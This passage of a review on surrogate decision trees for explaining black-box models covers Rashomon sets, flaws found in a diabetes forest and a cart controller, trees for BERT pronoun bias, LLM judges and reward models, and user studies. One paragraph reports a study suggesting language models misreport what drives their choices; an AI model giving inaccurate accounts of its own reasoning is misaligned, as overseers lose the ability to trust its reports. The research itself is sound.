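Here $L$ is a tree's error plus a penalty for each leaf, $T^*$ is the best tree, and $\epsilon$ is the loss someone is willing to accept. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to list the entire set for small trees on real data. It works by proving that large parts of the search space contain no good trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists the trees in order of quality, and *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) approximates the set more quickly.

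These programs learn from true outcomes. Vidal and Ferry's suggestion for optimal trees, replacing the outcomes with a black box's answers, should let them list surrogates as well. McTavish and colleagues used TreeFARMS to count trees of depth three or less whose loss was within 0.02 of the best:

| Data set | Near-best trees | Trees that differ in logic |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 2,135 |
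| Coupon offers | 666 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 4,657 |

Most of the trees are duplicates that test the same conditions in a different order or include a split that has no effect. Trees with different logic may also make the same predictions on all the available data. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) reports 5,497 near-best trees for the FICO credit data but only 347 distinct sets of predictions.

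A Rashomon set of surrogates might be smaller than one of models fitted to real outcomes, because real outcomes are noisy, whereas a black box normally gives the same answer to the same input. But anyone willing to lose two percentage points of fidelity may still have hundreds of trees to choose from. Aïvodji and colleagues found that equally faithful surrogates can differ widely in how fair they make a model look.

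*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error, which shrinks with more data, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper suggests reducing non-identifiability by allowing fewer kinds of explanation or by asking the system more informative questions.

The sensible first step with a set of surrogate trees is to merge those that express the same rule. McTavish and colleagues do this by rewriting each tree as a short logical formula, which is identical for equivalent trees. Without this step, rules with many equivalent trees get extra weight. In a simulation where only one feature mattered, counting each rule once brought the estimated importance of all three features more than 20% closer to the truth.

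A reader can then check what the remaining trees have in common. If nearly all of them split on missed payments, a small faithful tree probably needs that feature or something very close to it. If half use income and half use debt, the two are interchangeable for imitating the model on this data, and the published tree's choice between them doesn't show which one the model uses. A feature that appears in none of the trees is unnecessary for a good imitation, although the model may still use it. New queries that change one feature at a time can show which features the model uses.

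## What the trees have revealed and how well people read them

Researchers have used trees to find flaws in models, sometimes in branches well below the root. They have also tested whether people can read the trees correctly, which is separate from whether a tree describes its model accurately.

### A diabetes forest and a balancing cart

The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from their diabetes forest has a branch for patients over 50 with high cholesterol. In that branch, the tree predicts low risk for anyone with one of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and high risk for everyone else. A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known connection to diabetes. But patients with one of them have probably seen a doctor in the past year, who may have suggested ways to prevent diabetes. Patients who have not seen a doctor may not know they are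 at risk.

The data fit this explanation. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous doctor visits had a higher risk of diabetes than those with one visit, although people who visit doctors would normally be sicker. The researchers confirmed that the pattern was in the forest as well as the tree. It also appeared in a tree for a second forest, which they trained on another healthcare provider's patients.

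The forest's low-risk predictions for these patients could be correct, but acting on them could still be dangerous. If a clinic used the forest to decide who needs preventive care, it might withdraw that care from people whose risk is low because they receive it.

A ranking of features would not have revealed the problem. None of the features in this part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most influential, because their effect is limited to one group of patients. Abdominal pain, for example, had a correlation of 0.008 with high risk across all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol.

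Comparing the two providers' trees also drew attention to differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses. At the first provider, 30% of patients had the code for unspecified high cholesterol and 2% had the code for a mixed form. At the second, the figures were 18% and 19%. A model trained on one provider's records could therefore make errors on the other's.

The second flaw was in the controller that balances a pole on a cart. Its pushes should not depend on the cart's position, but the tree splits on it. Bastani and colleagues traced this to the simulation, which always starts the cart in about the same place, so position and velocity are closely related and the controller can use either. The tree also treats left and right differently, probably because the pole usually falls to the left at first. The controller might fail if the cart started elsewhere or the pole fell the other way.

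A surrogate tree can split on a feature that its model ignores, so the researchers compared what the tree showed about position with the controller's behaviour, and the two matched.

### TREPAC and the choice of a pronoun

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) uses trees to study gender bias in four BERT-family language models, which are trained to fill in missing words. The researchers gave each model sentences of the form "[blank] was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer" and recorded whether it gave "she" or "he" the higher probability. Five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations make 360 possible sentences. The researchers represented each sentence as 22 yes-or-no features, such as whether the occupation is "nurse".

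Their algorithm, TREPAC, draws random sentences, labels them with the language model, and grows a tree using entropy to choose the splits. It stops when the tree makes at most $k$ errors on the sample, reaches a size limit, or has no nodes left to expand. Unlike TREPAN, which generates more cases for the deeper nodes, TREPAC draws its whole sample at the start.

The guarantee comes from a framework called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. It requires a sample of size

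$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left[\ln\frac{|\mathcal{H}|\,(k+1)\,\epsilon^{1-k}}{\delta} + k\right] + k$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of trees under consideration. If the finished tree makes at most $k$ errors on this sample, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it disagrees with the model on no more than a share $\epsilon$ of sentences drawn in the same way. Ozaki and colleagues assume that some tree under consideration matches the model exactly, so a tree with few errors should exist. Finding one is still up to the algorithm.

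They chose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$. The formula then requires 277 sentences for trees with three splits and up to ten errors, and between 124 and 546 across all their settings.

The guarantee adds little here, because anyone could run the model on all 360 sentences and measure the tree's fidelity exactly. The method would be more useful for a template with millions of possible sentences. The guarantee is also loose. If a model chose "she" for every nurse and "he" for everyone else, a single-leaf tree that always answers "he" would be wrong about one sentence in eight (12.5%), which is within the permitted 20%.

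Occupation mattered most in the extracted trees. Half of the most common rules predicted "she" for nurses, while industrialists, footballers and boxers led to "he". These results agree with an earlier study that extracted rules from the same four models by a different method. Unlike a single bias score, the trees also show which occupations a model treats differently.

### Features that need names

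TREPAC could grow readable trees because the researchers built every sentence from a short list of named parts. Ordinary text and images have no such list. A tree for an image network could split on the brightness of one pixel, but people would learn little from it. Single words can work as features, and Yang and colleagues used them to find that a newsgroup classifier relied on email headers. However, a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

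Concept-based trees split on larger patterns that a person might recognise, such as a bird's yellow body. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, built such trees for a network that identifies 200 species of birds. Their method, TreeICE, starts from the activity in the network's last layer of image features. It puts this activity into a table $A$, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each of the layer's channels, and approximates the table as a product:

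$$A \approx S D, \qquad S, D \ge 0$$

Each row of $D$ is a concept, a pattern of channels that tend to be active together. $S$ records how strongly each concept appears at each position. TreeICE averages these strengths over an image to get one score per concept, then trains a CART tree to predict the network's output from the scores. Since the concepts have no names, the tree shows each one as five images in which it is strongest, with the relevant area highlighted. The reader has to work out what the images have in common.

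TreeICE's trees matched the network on 78.7% of test images on average, compared with 88.9% for a linear model that used the same concepts. Each tree covered only 4 to 14 of the 200 species. Unlike an ordinary surrogate tree, TreeICE needs access to the network's internal activity.

Another approach is to choose the names first. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, did this for robots that carry out long tasks such as making coffee. A language model proposed a list of concepts about the scene, such as whether a door is open. A second model, which can interpret images, labelled each training image yes or no for each concept. The researchers trained a small layer to predict these labels from the camera image, and a decision tree to choose the robot's next skill from those predictions.

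This tree is the robot's actual decision rule, so it doesn't have to match another model. If the robot makes a mistake because a door is wrongly recorded as open, a person can correct that value and see which skill the tree would select instead. But the tree does not explain why the door was recorded as open, or how the robot moves its arm once a skill is selected.

The meaning of a clearly named split can also depend on the model that applies it. In *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026), each split is a plain-language question that a separate model, called a judge, answers with "yes", "no" or "unknown". When two judges were given the same question about the same 5,243 cases, one answered "yes" 199 times and never chose "unknown", while the other answered "yes" 2,156 times and "unknown" 1,244 times.

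A tree works best with the judge it was built for. On 8,276 test cases about whether a written rule applies to someone's situation, a tree built for one judge was right 47.9% of the time when a second judge answered its questions. A tree built for the second judge was right 67.7% of the time, using about three questions per case. Asking that judge directly for the final decision was almost equally accurate, at 68.2%. A reviewer can see which question led to a mistake and correct it, but can't see how the judge reached each answer.

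### Trees for language models and reward models

Li (2025) used small trees to compare how language models judge the quality of answers. Each model saw pairs of responses to the same prompt and chose the better one. Human annotators had rated every response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each model, Li fitted a tree of depth three that predicts the model's choice from the differences between the two responses' ratings.

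The tree for GPT-4o closely resembled one fitted to human choices. Both split on helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, split first on verbosity, which suggests the model favoured detailed answers more than people did. To avoid relying on one tree per model, Li also averaged each feature's importance over 100 trees grown from resampled data.

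Many of the models' choices depended on which response came first. Li showed each pair in both orders and kept only the preferences that stayed the same. Of the 34 models tested, 13 were consistent on fewer than half of the pairs, and none reached 80%. Li dropped the models below 20%, but the tree still describes less than half of the judgements of some of the others. The tree's features are also limited to five human ratings. If a model prefers responses with bullet points, a tree can represent this only through any ratings related to bullet points.

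Li then placed a tree on top of a reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. A network with 27 billion parameters predicts the five ratings for each response, and a tree of depth three uses the differences between two responses' ratings to choose one. The combination scored 95.4 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 94.3 for the original reward model. The tree explains how the ratings lead to a choice, but not how the network calculates the ratings. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, a 2023 paper, tried to remove this gap by learning the reward function itself as a tree with soft splits.

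None of these trees explains a language model as a whole. TREPAC's trees cover the choice between two pronouns in one kind of sentence, and Li's cover the choice between two finished responses. They leave out nearly everything people use such models for, including writing the responses.

Asking a model for its reasons may be simpler than fitting a surrogate to these narrow choices, but the two can give different answers. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compared them using a linear surrogate instead of a tree. The surrogate predicted language models' choices on new cases much better than it predicted which attribute the models would name as their reason. Other versions of the surrogate gave the same result. Either the models misreport what drives their choices, or the surrogate matches the choices while relying on different attributes from the models.

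Rules about language models can also form a network instead of a tree. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) collects local explanations of an LLM judge's decisions, each listing the concepts that counted for and against the decision, and merges them into a network of concepts. The network keeps the relationships between concepts without requiring one question to come first, as a tree does.

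### Reading a tree correctly

Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to test whether people could use their trees. For the diabetes forest, the students answered five questions about a tree with 31 nodes and five about a rule list. They did better with the tree overall, even though it was much larger.

The results differed most clearly on a question about which parts of the explanation mattered for a particular group of patients. With the tree, 91% answered correctly, compared with 65% with the rule list, where the correct answer was that only the first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. A rule in a list applies only if none of the earlier ones do, so a reader has to keep those in mind, whereas a tree shows the conditions along a single path. For the cart controller, the students also did slightly better with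 a 15-node tree than with an unordered set of rules, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Questions like these measure whether someone understands the tree. To check whether the students would also have been right about the forest, the researchers tested four of the five diabetes questions on the forest. The correct answers for the tree matched the forest's on all four questions, and those for the rule list matched on three.

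When someone uses a tree to predict a model's output, both the reader's mistakes and the tree's mismatches with the model affect accuracy. Suppose a reader follows a tree correctly 77% of the time, the tree matches a two-class model 90% of the time, and the errors are unrelated. The reader then predicts the model's output correctly in $0.77 \times 0.9 + 0.23 \times 0.1 \approx 72\%$ of cases. The second term covers cases where the reader's mistake cancels the tree's.

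The 77% comes from a larger experiment. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network by hand. Participants then had to say what each model would answer if one input changed slightly. All the models were perfectly accurate on simple artificial data, and half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would give about 50%. The researchers analysed the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly:

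| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Participants did best with trees on both tasks. On the changed input, their answers for the neural network were not clearly better than guessing. Presentation may explain part of the difference, since people followed the tree as a diagram but had to fill in arithmetic worksheets for the other models. Each task also involved a single case, so the results show that people can follow one path through a tree but don't show that they understand the whole tree.

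A smaller study in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also favoured trees. Participants worked faster with trees and rule lists than with a neural network, and rated the trees and lists as easier to interpret.

### Larger trees and the limits of memory

Slack and colleagues also counted the basic operations a computer needs to reach each answer. In one of their trees, an answer five levels down takes 17 operations and one ten levels down takes 32. People took longer and made more mistakes with trees as the count rose. For logistic regression and neural networks, the count was not clearly related to accuracy, perhaps because it varied less.

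Slack and colleagues describe an earlier series of six studies, with 900 people, in which more complex sets of if-then rules slowed people down but did not significantly affect how often they were right. Experiments like these may understate the difficulty because of how they select participants. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) recruited 100 people for each of six experiments and kept only those who could already do the task reasonably well. This left 88 and 73 people in the two experiments on the size of explanations, so the accuracy figures leave out many of the people who would have struggled most.

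People may also not notice when they misunderstand an explanation. For *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues asked 50 members of the public to read explanations of trees that predict heart disease. Some explanations gave only the rule that applied to one patient, while others listed all the tree's rules for high risk. After reading each one, participants marked which features the model used and rated how well they understood it.

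Participants made more errors with the more complex explanations, but their ratings of their own understanding did not change significantly. The more complex trees had nine or ten leaves instead of six, but they also included rules that contradicted common assumptions about health. Most participants preferred to see all the rules, while a smaller group preferred to see only the one that applied to the patient.

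Trees are even harder to use from memory. In *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), people used a decision tree's rules to identify the highest-ranked entries in a database. They did well while they could see the rules, but much worse from memory. The tree had ten leaves for the highest-ranked entries and was seven levels deep, so some rules may have had seven conditions. The drop in performance fits Molnar's concern about short-term memory, but the study also shows that keeping the tree in view removes much of the problem.

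In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, one participant called decision trees "the most logical one". Others had trouble even with a tree that used only two features, and one thought it looked like a computer program. Some suggested highlighting the path for their own case.

### Predicting the model itself

Mutahar and Miller tested readers' understanding of the black box more directly. They gave people either a concept-based tree or the linear explanation and asked them to predict which of four bird species the image network would choose. Each person studied three examples and then answered six test questions. An answer was correct if it matched the network's prediction, even when the network was wrong about the bird.

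People using the tree predicted the network's output correctly 74.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for those using the linear explanation. They were also more confident and took about as long. The linear explanation was less useful to these readers even though it had matched the network more closely in the computer tests. People may gain more from a less precise explanation if they can follow it.

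The evidence for this is fairly limited. After the researchers removed incomplete and unusually fast responses, only 70 of the original 102 remained, 35 in each group. The difference in accuracy was significant in a one-sided test ($p = 0.02$), but it could be much smaller in a repeat with more people. Each question also involved only four of the network's 200 species.

The tree did not clearly make people trust the network more. On a five-point scale, average trust was 4.4 with the tree and 4.1 with the linear explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

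### Misleading explanations and trust

The features an explanation mentions can have a much larger effect on trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, which experts in law and criminal justice considered unacceptable. They then wrote an explanation that left out both and mentioned features the experts expected, such as previous time in jail. The experts were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing this explanation as after seeing the model's actual rules.

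The explanation was a set of nested if-then rules, but a tree could mislead in the same way. Suppose a model uses race, and everyone's race can be worked out exactly from their neighbourhood and income. A tree that splits only on neighbourhood and income could then match all the model's decisions without including race.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a condition under which a misleading explanation must exist for an unacceptable model:

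$$L(E,B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \le \epsilon_+$$

Here $L(E,B)$ is how often the best unrestricted explanation $E$ disagrees with the black box $B$. The term $\epsilon_R$ is how often $B$ disagrees with the best model that avoids the forbidden features and uses the expected ones. The term $\epsilon_A$ is the fidelity lost by holding an explanation of that restricted model to the same restrictions, and $\epsilon_+$ is the most disagreement that readers will accept. If the three quantities on the left are 5%, 3% and 1%, the left side totals 12%, so anyone who accepts an explanation with 88% fidelity could be misled.

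This experiment tested whether people would believe a misleading surrogate, whereas the research on fairwashing measured only how well a surrogate could hide unfairness. The factor of 9.8 compares a deliberately misleading explanation with full disclosure of an unacceptable model, so it does not show how often honest surrogates mislead people. Still, the experts could understand every rule in the explanation and be wrong about the model.
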